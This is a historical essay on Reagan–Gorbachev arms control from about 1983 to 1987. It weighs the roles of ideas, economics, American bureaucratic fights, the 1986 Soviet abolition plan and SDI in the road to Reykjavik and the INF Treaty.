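A skeptic can accept this history and still deny that the ideas mattered much. The idea of mutual security had existed since the 1950s, but Soviet leaders adopted it only when their economy was failing. Perhaps they had to retreat and chose the most dignified justification available. Gorbachev's own remarks about the cost of the arms race partly support this objection, which Brooks and Wohlforth have developed in a long dispute with English.

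The best way to separate the influence of ideas from that of savings is to look at decisions where the two favored different choices. The test moratorium and the INF Treaty both had military disadvantages and saved little money. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that "we should not touch our allocations for defense," which would be odd if the budget were forcing him to disarm. He may have said it to reassure the generals. But in 2021 he called his failure to cut military spending sharply around 1986 a mistake, and blamed it on Ryzhkov's government, which refused to change the plan or the budget.

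Planning records from 1985 and 1986 would be better evidence. The skeptics would have a good case if those records showed finance and planning officials demanding military cuts before Gorbachev's advisers argued for them on security grounds. What is known suggests otherwise. The defense analyst Michael MccGwire, cited by Patman, believed that the plan for 1986–90 originally raised military spending by around 40 percent. That figure is well above what the CIA expected and may be too high, but officials who thought retreat was already unavoidable would not have planned any substantial increase.

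The skeptics have a stronger case for the later treaties. The historian in Boston Review dates serious budget pressure to the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty, but still considers Gorbachev's reforming ideology the more decisive cause of disarmament. By the time the CFE talks opened in March 1989, even a Soviet leader with no interest in new thinking would have had strong reasons to want a smaller army.

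## What changed on the American side?

Gorbachev's concessions could become treaties only if Washington accepted them, and Reagan's government disagreed about whether to negotiate with Moscow at all. Shultz and the State Department wanted to negotiate. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, and Richard Perle, the assistant secretary who handled arms control at the Pentagon, distrusted negotiations. The two sides fought for years, and Reagan, who disliked settling quarrels between his advisers, rarely intervened.

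Both camps could claim to be carrying out the same policy. On 17 January 1983 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75 (NSDD 75). According to the State Department's historians, it was drafted by Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia on the National Security Council staff. The text, the White House's *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (1983), gave officials three tasks. The first was to resist Soviet expansion, and the others were to encourage what change they could inside the Soviet system and to seek agreements based on strict reciprocity.

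Weinberger could point to the directive's instructions on pressure. Officials were to avoid making the Soviet leaders' economic choices easier, resist an agenda that consisted mainly of arms control, and make sure nobody mistook a summit for an improvement in relations unless Soviet conduct had changed. Shultz could point to the promise of a "serious effort" to negotiate arms agreements. The directive also set the American terms as large, verifiable reductions to equal levels of comparable weapons, which meant the Soviet Union would have to cut more wherever it was ahead. Pipes wrote that a rapid breakthrough with Moscow was unlikely.

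### The case for talking and the case for waiting

Two days after Reagan signed the directive, Shultz sent him a memo arguing that talks were worth having even if relations never improved, because they would help Washington manage a long rivalry and keep the initiative. Kieninger describes in *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* how Shultz started with small problems. In February 1983 he brought Dobrynin to the White House, where Reagan asked Moscow to let a group of Pentecostal Christians emigrate. They had lived in the American embassy for almost five years. Reagan promised not to treat their release as a victory, and they left that July.

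Shultz also gave up "linkage", Henry Kissinger's practice of making progress on one issue depend on Soviet behavior on others. Kieninger points out that under linkage, any crisis could halt arms control. Shultz instead kept an appointment with Gromyko days after the Korean airliner disaster and used it to protest.

Weinberger thought talks rewarded the Soviets for very little. In March 1984 he told Reagan that Moscow did not want to give him a victory and would offer only an agreement he could take no credit for. He also warned that the Soviets would sense weakness if Americans seemed eager. He thought little of earlier treaties. "Recent history shows that arms control has hardly been a raving success," he said in October 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*.

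His complaints about Soviet cheating had a factual basis. Every American agency, including the State Department, agreed that a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* (1989), which generally sided with the Pentagon. Shevardnadze admitted the violation in 1989.

Fred Ikle, Weinberger's undersecretary for policy, argued for patience on economic grounds. He wrote in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)* (1986) that shortages of hard currency were forcing Gorbachev to be selective about military spending, so this was a good time to move Moscow gradually toward a smaller military effort. If he was right, the United States could get Soviet cuts without giving up much in return. But his argument assumed that Americans could wait longer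 than the Soviets.

### Reagan the abolitionist

Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, which hardly any of his officials did. In the summer of 1979, before he was president, he visited the command center in Colorado that watched for incoming missiles and asked what would happen if a large Soviet missile struck it. The commanding general answered that it "would blow us away" and that he could give an American city ten to fifteen minutes' warning, as Hunt and Reynolds recount in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*. Reagan was appalled that so much money had bought no protection.

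James Graham Wilson, a State Department historian who compiled many of the official records, used to doubt that Reagan was serious about abolishing nuclear weapons. In *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, Wilson (2025) explains that he is now convinced, after some 20 years in the files. Minutes of a secret meeting in December 1984 give the president's goal as "the total elimination of nuclear weapons." Reagan had said much the same in public, but he had no voters or allies to impress at this meeting.

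Shultz gained from this because it made negotiation part of Reagan's own program. Weinberger could call a particular Soviet offer a trick, but he could not easily attack the aim of having fewer missiles. When he and other hawks dismissed Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986 as a publicity stunt, Reagan told them to reply that the United States shared its overall goals.

Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons could also get in the way of an agreement. He saw SDI as insurance against a future madman who might build missiles after everyone else had scrapped theirs, so he would not trade it away. His officials also would not support full abolition. In November 1986 he ordered the military and the CIA to study how the superpowers could eliminate all their long-range ballistic missiles within ten years. The army's chief of staff told him that ground forces would then need faster modernization,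 at an estimated cost of $180 billion. In April 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reported that the country could avoid either extra risk or extra cost, but not both. Reagan's security adviser recommended going no further unless Moscow changed its position.

During this review, Weinberger said that the United States had the resources for larger conventional forces but "we don't have the votes" in Congress, while the Soviets could make up for their smaller resources with further sacrifices. The Democrats had just won control of the Senate, and a new deficit law was squeezing the defense budget. His remark fits badly with Ikle's case for patience, since it suggests that American political support might run out before Soviet endurance did.

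### Returning to Geneva

Shultz won the argument over whether to resume arms talks. In September 1984 he wanted to begin strategic negotiations right away, and asked what the administration had been doing for four years. Weinberger thought it was the wrong time for any proposal. After Reagan was reelected in November, Chernenko wrote to suggest new talks. In January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko agreed to separate tracks for intermediate-range missiles, long-range weapons, and defense and space.

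Shultz had several advantages by then. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's records shows that he had been meeting Reagan every week since June 1983, after a struggle with the National Security Council staff over access, and that he had an ally on that staff in Matlock. Reagan wanted to negotiate and felt freer to do so after the election. The American missiles had also arrived in Europe, so it was harder to argue that Washington would be negotiating from weakness. Weinberger lost little, because agreeing to discuss space weapons did not commit the United States to limiting SDI.

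### What did the ABM Treaty allow?

The dispute over the ABM Treaty decided how much SDI could be tested. The treaty banned the development and testing of missile defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. Officials had told Congress that the ban covered new technologies, such as lasers. In October 1985 McFarlane, still the national security adviser, appeared to say on television that the treaty allowed work on such weapons up to and including testing. The next day Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Shultz, warned McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the statement could contradict what the administration had told Congress and the allies.

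Reagan compromised between the two sides in a directive of 11 October, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (White House, 1985). He called the broader interpretation of the treaty "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrower one, acknowledging that this would slow the research and affect its cost.

Weinberger tried to reopen the question in early 1987. By his account, engineers had redesigned one SDI experiment to miss a target it was originally meant to intercept. Another Office of the Historian document, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, shows how Shultz held him off. Shultz insisted that Reagan consult Congress and the allies before deciding anything, but didn't argue that the broad interpretation was wrong. He then said that the legal work would take three months and that he had no idea how long Congress would need. Weinberger objected that even a three-month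 delay would block necessary experiments and encourage people who wanted to stop them permanently.

Someone had leaked the previous week's discussion, which made a quick decision almost impossible. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who now chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, was already reviewing the negotiating record himself. In March he publicly rejected the broad interpretation, and later that year Congress refused to fund tests that depended on it. Shultz therefore won in practice, but owed much of his victory to Congress.

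The State Department proposed negotiating with Moscow over which tests the treaty allowed, using limits such as the power of a laser or the speed of an interceptor. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy (Ikle)*, Ikle urged Weinberger to nip this "poisonous plant" in the bud and attached a draft message for Reagan. According to the Heritage Foundation, Reagan explicitly rejected limits on SDI tests in space, though the Joint Chiefs had sided with the State Department in favoring negotiations about them.

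### The end of SALT II

Weinberger had more success over SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range weapons. The Senate had never approved it, but Reagan had promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In June 1985 he decided to dismantle a missile submarine to stay within the treaty's limits. That November Weinberger wrote him a letter opposing any commitment to keep observing the treaty, and the New York Times printed it three days before the Geneva summit. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser at the summit, accused the administration of trying to "torpedo" the meeting, according to the New York Post's *Cap Cites 22 SALT Breaches* (1985). Shultz had already kept Weinberger from going to Geneva.

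The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record that Reagan's advisers argued over the treaty in front of him in April 1986. Weinberger called it meaningless and wanted Moscow to see that violations had consequences. Shultz replied that the United States was winning nearly everywhere, but that the Soviets were better at producing nuclear weapons because no legislature restrained them. Breaking the limits would therefore free the Soviets to use that advantage. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that any of the options would affect the military balance and mainly wanted Congress to fund the weapons already planned.

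Reagan chose to scrap two more old submarines, which kept the United States within the SALT II limits for a few months, and announced that he would then exceed them. According to Gregg and Watson's *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)*, his security adviser expected the compromise to please neither Shultz nor Weinberger. But Weinberger largely got what he wanted that November, when the United States exceeded the SALT II limit by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

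Soviet violations were only part of the reason. In *Statement on Soviet and United States Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1986) complained that SALT II had allowed both arsenals to grow. The treaty permitted each side 820 launchers for land-based missiles with multiple warheads, when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons helped Weinberger in this case, though it usually helped Shultz.

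Gorbachev made his biggest offers in the year after Reagan abandoned SALT II, which counts against the view that American restraint drew concessions out of Moscow. Gregg and Watson had predicted that Gorbachev would protest the decision but still want a summit, because he needed one for domestic political reasons.

### Scandal and new advisers

In November 1986 Americans learned that White House officials had secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, who with Perle had opposed any compromise on SDI testing at Reykjavik a month earlier, lost his job as national security adviser over the Iran–Contra scandal. Frank Carlucci replaced him on 2 December, according to the State Department. William Casey, the hawkish director of the CIA, fell ill that month and never returned to work. Perle left the Pentagon in 1987. The scandal discredited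 neither Shultz nor Weinberger, since both had opposed the arms sales, but it shifted the balance among Reagan's advisers in Shultz's favor.

It also weakened Reagan for most of a year. Wilson wonders whether this made it harder for him to overrule the officials who disliked his plan to eliminate ballistic missiles, but says he does not know. Political weakness also gave Reagan a reason to want a treaty, but it can't be the main reason he signed the INF Treaty, since he had proposed its central bargain in 1981.

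Weinberger resigned in November 1987, citing his wife's health. Carlucci replaced him on the 23rd, and General Colin Powell became national security adviser. These changes came too late to explain the INF Treaty, because the two governments had settled its outline in September and Reagan signed it on December 8. Weinberger had not been an obstacle to the treaty either. The zero option had come from the Pentagon, where many officials saw it as public relations and expected the Soviets to refuse, so they could hardly object when Gorbachev accepted. The new team worked together much better, but it could not finish START before Reagan left office.

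### The Senate's condition

The Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Moscow. Some conservatives feared that removing the missiles would leave Western Europe more exposed to the larger Soviet armies. They won few votes, partly because the Soviet Union was giving up far more missiles and had accepted foreign inspectors, and partly because it was hard to accuse Reagan of being soft on communism.

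The dispute over the ABM Treaty caused more trouble. The administration had reinterpreted that treaty thirteen years after the Senate approved it, and senators did not want this to happen again. They attached a condition to the INF Treaty requiring the United States to interpret it as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of approval.

### Did Washington need Gorbachev?

The American turn toward negotiation began before Gorbachev took power. Shultz's memo and Reagan's meeting with Dobrynin date from early 1983, and the two sides agreed to resume talks two months before Chernenko died. But before Gorbachev, this turn had produced only some exit permits and a new negotiating forum, not an arms treaty.

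Reagan got roughly the INF terms he had proposed in 1981, and his policy on SALT II hardened in 1986. The change in Washington therefore better explains why Reagan was ready to accept Soviet concessions than why Gorbachev made them. Wilson considers Reagan's ambition, Nitze's bureaucratic skill, and Gorbachev's hopes for disarmament essential to the INF Treaty. Calling Nitze's skill essential seems too strong, because even a Pentagon-led government would have struggled to refuse its own proposal.

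Shultz may also have mattered indirectly. If Gorbachev separated the INF Treaty from SDI partly because he had begun to trust the Americans, then Shultz's years of patient meetings helped bring about that concession. Weinberger's approach would have given Gorbachev less reason for trust. Reagan's trust, in turn, depended on Gorbachev. In Red Square on 31 May 1988, a reporter asked Reagan whether he still thought he was in an evil empire, and Reagan said he had been talking about "another time, another era." Gorbachev had privately urged him in March to say something similar, and by then Gorbachev's reforms had given him a reason to do so.

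## What was the 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons for?

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed that all the nuclear powers scrap all their nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. The US government had almost no warning. Dobrynin gave Shultz a letter for Reagan that day and, according to the State Department, told him that Gorbachev would publish its contents within hours.

Reagan and Gorbachev had first met two months earlier, at Geneva, in the first superpower summit in more than six years. There they issued their declaration that a nuclear war could not be won. They also accepted the principle of halving offensive nuclear arms and agreed to seek an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles, as Reagan reminded the Soviet people in a New Year's message printed by the Los Angeles Times (1986). But they had not settled which weapons to halve, and the talks soon stalled. The Americans had presented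 a detailed plan on 1 November and were still waiting for an answer in January.

Geneva may have mattered more for what Gorbachev learned about Reagan. Savranskaya and Blanton write that he discovered Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

### The three stages

Gorbachev (1986), in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons by Year 2000*, set out a timetable with a first stage of five to eight years. The superpowers would halve the nuclear arms that could reach each other's territory, keeping no more than 6,000 warheads each. They would also eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe and stop nuclear tests from the start. Britain and France would promise not to build up their forces, and the United States would promise not to transfer missiles of either range to other countries, which would have blocked Britain's purchase of American Trident missiles.

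The second stage would begin by 1990 and last five to seven years. Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals and keep their weapons off foreign soil, and all the nuclear powers would stop testing. Once the superpowers had halved their long-range forces, all the nuclear powers would scrap their tactical weapons (those with ranges of up to 1,000 kilometers). The third stage, starting by 1995, would eliminate the remaining nuclear weapons. Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection at every stage.

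Gorbachev made the cuts in long-range weapons depend on both sides renouncing the development, testing and deployment of "space strike weapons", which meant the end of SDI. He attached no such condition to the missiles in Europe. On the American side, *Response to Gorbachev Public Diplomacy Plan* (Steiner, 1986) listed this "apparent delink from SDI" among the plan's promising features, though Gorbachev tied the European missiles to SDI again at Reykjavik that October.

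On missiles in Europe, Gorbachev had also changed his position on British and French forces. In October 1985 he had offered to negotiate limits that would balance their weapons against the SS-20s, but both governments had refused, according to The Press' *Not all smokescreen, propaganda* (1986). In the 1986 plan he asked only that they not build up their forces. On long-range weapons, a British minister told Parliament that the plan contained nothing new (Hansard 1986), and American officials agreed.

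They also objected to the counting rule, which would have limited arms that could "reach each other's territory." It would have covered American missiles and aircraft based in Europe but left out most Soviet weapons of the same kind, which could not reach the United States.

### A plan from the General Staff

Akhromeyev first told Kornienko, then deputy foreign minister, about the plan in the spring of 1985. He was working on it with General Nikolai Chervov, who headed the General Staff's treaty department, and a few other experts. They had a draft by midsummer but kept it to themselves for the rest of the year. Savranskaya and Blanton explain that the drafters were waiting for a moment when Soviet leaders would be likely to accept it and the Americans might listen. General Viktor Starodubov, a Soviet arms control specialist, recalled that the drafters thought the moment had come after Geneva.

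At the end of December Akhromeyev took the plan to the defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, and Kornienko took it to Shevardnadze. Chervov carried it to Gorbachev, who was on vacation in Crimea. Gorbachev approved it and presented it to the Politburo in early January. Shevardnadze therefore seems to have seen the plan only about two weeks before the public did, though his deputy had known about it for more than six months.

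Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, wrote that the drafters saw almost no chance that the Americans would accept the plan. They expected it to give them a strong negotiating position and some good publicity, much as the Pentagon had expected of the zero option. American acceptance would have suited them too. By Starodubov's account, Akhromeyev reasoned that the Soviet Union could then "make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons," since NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger armies. The first stage would also have removed the Pershing IIs.

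Starodubov may have made the plan look shrewder than it was. He published his account in 2007 in *From Disarmament to Capitulation*, so he had a reason to contrast Akhromeyev's caution with what Gorbachev did later. But American officials independently saw the same advantage for Moscow. The annex to Poindexter (1986), in *Background Material for the February 3 NSPG Meeting on Responding to Gorbachev*, warned that without nuclear weapons there would be little to deter hostile powers unless someone first corrected the imbalance in conventional forces. This confirms that the advantage was real, but not that Akhromeyev wrote the plan to exploit it. He may also have believed in the plan, since he thought nobody could win a nuclear war. That belief and the Soviet lead in tanks both gave him good reason to want nuclear weapons gone.

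Gorbachev wanted a bold offer that would restart the talks, and thought Reagan might accept this one. Grachev adds that adopting a plan written by Akhromeyev and Kornienko let Gorbachev "trap" his own military into supporting deep cuts. The two men presented the plan to the press the day after it was announced. After publicly calling for zero nuclear weapons, Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, could hardly object that halving them was reckless. The claim comes from a sympathetic biographer, so it is hard to say whether Gorbachev planned this in Crimea or only benefited from it later.

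### Three possible answers

Reagan publicly welcomed the proposal the same day, in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986) that presented it as building on American ideas. He was at least as positive in private, writing in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down." According to Nitze, Reagan's first question was why they should wait until 2000. The declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016) show that few of his officials shared his enthusiasm.

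Perle called a world without nuclear weapons "a disaster, a total delusion." According to Shultz, Perle opposed even holding a National Security Council discussion, because Reagan would then order his staff to draw up a program for abolition. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, thought Gorbachev was using Reagan's vision "as bait to stop SDI" (Adelman 1986, *Responding to Gorbachev's January Proposal*). Weinberger dismissed the offer as "warmed-over Soviet ideas" in the Department of Defense's *Choosing a Response to the Gorbachev Proposal*.

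Reagan's staff gave him three options. Weinberger and the Joint Chiefs preferred the first, which was to change nothing and ask Moscow to answer the November proposals. Adelman and the Geneva negotiators preferred the second, which was to endorse abolition without a date, refuse to discuss the later stages, and make a new offer only on intermediate-range missiles.

Shultz and Nitze wanted the third option, which added concessions on long-range weapons and missile defense. The United States would exempt single-warhead missiles from its proposed ban on mobile long-range missiles, and would not seek to amend the ABM Treaty while both sides were halving their arsenals. Shultz thought the United States would give up little by waiting, because nobody could deploy SDI that soon.

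Shultz (1986), in *Responding to Gorbachev's Arms Control Proposal*, did not claim to know whether Gorbachev was sincere. He wrote that some would call the initiative cynical propaganda, and added, "Who knows." He argued that a substantive reply made sense either way. If Gorbachev was serious, the talks would move forward, and if he wasn't, Reagan would be better placed to win the argument in public. Shultz also called the first stage "fail-safe" because SDI would continue and the British and French would keep their weapons.

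Two weeks earlier, Shultz had given the State Department's arms control group a more self-interested reason to take abolition seriously. He told them that the Soviet Union was a superpower "only because it is a nuclear and ballistic missile superpower." By that reasoning, the United States would gain more from abolition than the Soviet Union would. Akhromeyev reportedly believed almost the reverse, that the Soviet Union would be stronger without nuclear weapons because of its army. Shultz was also counting American economic and political strength.

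When Reagan's advisers met on 3 February, Shultz retreated to the second option. Weinberger remarked that the difference between the options was "narrow but profound." The minutes of the National Security Planning Group (1986) also show Reagan calling for the Soviets to "expose the fact that they are not really serious" about reductions. The National Security Archive suggests that he was taking a harder line for the benefit of the skeptics in the room. But he was also wary in his diary that day, writing that if the plan was a publicity stunt, the Soviets would reveal it themselves. His doubts about Gorbachev's sincerity were compatible with wanting abolition himself.

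### The allies and the reply of 22 February

Reagan then sent Nitze to six European capitals and Edward Rowny, another arms control adviser, to Asia and Australia. Their reports, in the White House's *Allied Views on a Response to Gorbachev* (1986), describe governments that wanted a friendly reply but disliked much of the plan. The Europeans thought Gorbachev had designed it to divide NATO. Some feared that removing American missiles from Europe would weaken the American commitment to defend it. Only the West Germans supported both complete abolition and the removal of intermediate-range missiles from Europe.

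Thatcher was the bluntest, telling Reagan that the proposal was "dangerous". She told Gorbachev that an "arbitrary time-table" was not practical and that his conditions for British forces were "unreasonable and unacceptable" (Thatcher 1986).

The allies had practical reasons to worry even if nobody carried out the plan. Poindexter's annex raised the question of why Britain should spend its limited money on Trident if it would have to give the missiles up in about eight years. Treating abolition by 1999 as possible could have stopped Western governments from modernizing their forces, which would have benefited the Soviet Union.

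Asian governments had a different effect on American policy. Washington had been considering an offer to eliminate the missiles in Europe but only halve those in Soviet Asia at first. A newspaper revealed this just before Rowny reached Tokyo, and he came home recommending that the United States restate its commitment to worldwide elimination. Reagan already leaned that way. On 3 February he had suggested that the United States could put its own missiles in Alaska if Moscow kept some in Asia. The final American proposal was to eliminate the missiles worldwide by the end of 1989, close to what the two sides signed in 1987.

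Reagan (1986), in *Letter from Reagan to Gorbachev*, called the Soviet plan a positive step and endorsed abolition, but only once conditions made it feasible, including a better balance of conventional forces and progress on regional conflicts. He refused to limit research on SDI, stop nuclear tests, or negotiate for Britain and France. His only new proposal concerned intermediate-range missiles, not long-range weapons.

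The public relations guidance issued that day was less welcoming than the letter. Under it, officials were to treat the Soviet ideas as a response to American ones and avoid calling them "Gorbachev proposals." Gorbachev concluded that the West had dismissed his plan as propaganda. In April he asked visiting American congressmen why, if it was propaganda, nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word."

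### Propaganda or policy?

Nobody accepted Gorbachev's whole plan, so we don't know whether he would have carried it out. What happened to its separate parts is better evidence of his intentions.

| Proposal of January 1986 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Eliminate American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Europe | The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated them worldwide, along with shorter-range missiles |
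| Halve long-range arms to 6,000 warheads each, if both sides renounce space weapons | START in 1991 set a ceiling of 6,000 counted warheads, with no limits on missile defenses |
| Stop all nuclear tests | Moscow ended its own moratorium in 1987. Governments signed a test ban in 1996, but it has not entered into force |
| Freeze British and French forces, then bring them into the cuts | Neither country joined a treaty, though both made cuts after the Cold War |
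| Abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999 | Did not happen |

The 1999 deadline was mostly propaganda. It depended on three other governments that had agreed to nothing, and Gorbachev announced it before Reagan could reply. But much of the first stage became policy. The INF Treaty and START differ from the January proposal mainly because Gorbachev dropped a condition or gave up more missiles. If he had only wanted to embarrass Washington, he could have stopped after Reagan's disappointing reply in February.

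These concessions don't prove that he was sincere in January, since Chernobyl and his later meetings with Reagan may have changed his mind. But he gave ground on conventional weapons within a few months. In an internal discussion that spring, he complained that the Americans had answered a nuclear proposal by trying to "slip us the topic of conventional weapons," but added that "we are prepared to resolve that issue as well." The National Security Archive thinks this was probably the first such offer in internal Soviet discussions. It put at risk the advantage that, by Starodubov's account, Akhromeyev had hoped to keep.

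The plan also had some effect in Washington. According to the State Department, Reagan told his officials in June to take Soviet proposals seriously and develop counterproposals. Matlock sketched an American plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, though the files contain no sign that Poindexter approved it.

### The generals' share of the credit

The 1986 plan, Gorbachev's first comprehensive disarmament program, came from the General Staff. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reformers supplied the ideas for arms control and generals resisted them. Gorbachev announced the plan before Chernyaev became his foreign policy assistant, and Shevardnadze, the most senior new thinker in the government, had no part in writing it. Savranskaya and Blanton see it as the first public sign that the military itself had changed its mind about fighting a nuclear war.

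But someone could favor abolishing nuclear weapons without accepting new thinking. Akhromeyev's plan, as Starodubov explained it, would have made the Soviet Union safer by leaving NATO exposed to a larger Soviet army. New thinking required Soviet leaders to care whether NATO felt safe too. The influence of new thinking is easier to see in what Gorbachev added later, such as his willingness to discuss the conventional imbalance, than in the plan itself.

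The drafters also depended on Gorbachev. Akhromeyev already headed the General Staff under Chernenko, but he seems to have begun work on the abolition plan only after Gorbachev took power. He then held back the finished draft until he thought Gorbachev would accept it.

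## Why did Moscow drop its Star Wars condition and accept the INF Treaty?

At Reykjavik in October 1986 Gorbachev refused to give up his intermediate-range missiles in Europe unless Reagan limited SDI. The following February he dropped the condition, and in December he signed the INF Treaty. Reagan had conceded nothing on SDI in the meantime.

### What alarmed Moscow

SDI was a program that researched ways to destroy Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. Some of the proposed weapons would fire from the ground. Others, such as lasers and particle-beam weapons, would orbit the earth and attack missiles as they rose. Reagan hoped that a good enough shield would make nuclear weapons obsolete.

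Soviet planners thought Star Wars would make an American attack more tempting. A mediocre shield would be useless against thousands of warheads arriving at once, but it might stop the few Soviet missiles that survived an American first strike. The fear was understandable, since American intelligence analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet missile defenses in 1983, as Podvig points out in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a study of Soviet documents.

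Moscow also worried that SDI could attack targets on the ground. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have mostly overlooked this fear, although Soviet officials kept calling SDI "space-strike weapons." In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that lasers in orbit could carry out a disarming first strike "practically instantly." American physicists who briefed the State Department in March 1986 judged that such lasers could damage parked aircraft or blind people over large areas. But they considered nuclear weapons far more effective, so they saw no reason for Washington to want the lasers. Reagan gave Gorbachev much the same answer at Reykjavik.

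The physicists were probably right, but their argument depended on American intentions. Gorbachev had told Reagan that governments judge a weapon by what it can do. His fear of a surprise attack from space also helps explain why he cared so much about where the Americans tested their lasers, since a laser that had worked in orbit would be a threat to him even if it made a poor missile shield.

### Copying SDI, then getting around it

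Soviet scientists were skeptical of SDI early on. A government commission under Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The arms industry nevertheless saw a chance to get money for its own projects, and on 15 July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs. D-20 covered ground-based defenses for Moscow and for missile silos, and SK-1000 covered space-based defenses and anti-satellite weapons. The industry also put nearly every Soviet rocket and satellite project into SK-1000, including the Mir space station, probably because the label made funding easier to get. The technology was meant to be ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own shield.

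Podvig finds that this approach lost support after Reykjavik. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked for faster work on ways to defeat an American shield. In July 1987 officials presented the resulting plans, which relied mostly on proven technology and were fairly cheap. Missiles could burn their fuel faster, leaving less time to hit them, spin so that a laser could not heat one spot, or release better decoys. One design gave each SS-18 eight second stages, so the defense would face eight targets early in the flight. Other projects were for shooting down the American satellites. The Soviet Union never deployed most of this, because it was a fallback in case arms control failed.

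In Podvig's account, these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to cut their missiles. That may be true of START, but the plans came too late to explain the INF Treaty, since Gorbachev gave up the SDI condition five months before they were ready. At most, he was acting on Velikhov and Sagdeev's earlier advice that countermeasures would cost much less than the shield.

Podvig concludes that SDI did more to obstruct arms control than to advance it. He found no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its long-range missiles for limits on SDI, and it was prepared to postpone reductions until Washington changed its mind. SDI also strengthened the Soviet officials who profited from the arms race, because they could demand matching programs. Podvig doubts that SDI helped bring Soviet negotiators back to Geneva in 1985. If limiting it had been their main aim, he argues, they would have offered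 concessions in return, but their positions had barely changed since 1983. This argument is less convincing, because worry about SDI could have brought Moscow back to the talks without making it concede anything.

He also finds no evidence that responding to SDI measurably strained the Soviet economy. The most expensive projects began before SDI, and most of the new ones never got past the planning stage.

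### The case that SDI helped

Others argue that SDI forced Moscow to settle by threatening it with a technological contest it could not win. The best evidence for this comes from Kataev's papers, the collection that Podvig also used. According to a Soviet background paper for Reykjavik, which Holloway published, the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based defenses because of inferior computers, optics and infrared sensors, a shortage of test facilities and precision machinery, and a late start. Another draft recommended a ten-year ban on testing in space partly because it would let the Soviet Union reduce its lag.

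Podvig's finding about costs does not refute this argument, because he measures what the Soviet Union spent, while Gorbachev warned the Politburo before Reykjavik about the cost of a future race. If he expected such a race, he had good reason to offer a lot to prevent it, as he did at Reykjavik.

But the background paper also rated the two countries roughly equal in ground-based defenses and projected full deployment in space only after 2010. If fear of losing the contest drove Gorbachev's concessions, he should have insisted on limits to SDI in return, but the INF Treaty contained none. SDI probably helped bring him to Reykjavik with large offers and then kept him from concluding a deal there.

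### Reykjavik

In a letter of 15 September 1986, Gorbachev proposed a quick one-on-one meeting in Iceland or London because the Geneva negotiations were stuck. American officials expected only to prepare for a later summit. One White House specialist predicted that Gorbachev would be coy about his intentions (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006, *The Reykjavik File*).

Gorbachev instead proposed that both sides halve their long-range weapons, including the Soviet SS-18s that worried Washington most. They would also eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and he would drop his demands about British and French forces. His final fallback on Asia was for the Soviet Union to keep 100 warheads there while the United States kept 100 on its own territory. In return, he wanted both countries to promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years and to test space-based defenses only in laboratories.

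These offers went further than his experts advised. The preferred option in a draft that Holloway attributes to Akhromeyev and his colleagues was to keep 33 SS-20s, with 100 warheads, in Europe. According to the draft, if the Soviet Union gave them all up and left British and French forces alone, NATO would have twice as many medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe by 1995. Gorbachev overruled this advice, a decision that is easier to explain by his convictions than by what his military told him about the balance of forces.

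By the last afternoon, 12 October, the two leaders had agreed to halve long-range weapons within five years. Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles over the following five years, after which either side could deploy defenses. Gorbachev wanted to eliminate all long-range weapons in that period, including bombers, in which the United States was strong. According to the American record of the session, the US Department of State's *Cold War* (1986), Reagan then said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

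Gorbachev then returned to the word "laboratory." Without that word, he said, the United States could spend ten years developing a space-based shield while the Soviet Union was scrapping its missiles. Reagan answered that there would be no missiles left for the shield to stop, and repeated that he wanted it only as insurance. He had also offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share milking machines.

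Both men appealed to politics at home. Reagan had promised Americans he would not give up SDI, and said right-wing critics were already "kicking his brains out." He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favor. Gorbachev said Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to cut missiles while the Americans went ahead with tests in space. He said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan accepted a ban on those tests. Reagan refused, and the meeting ended without any agreement.

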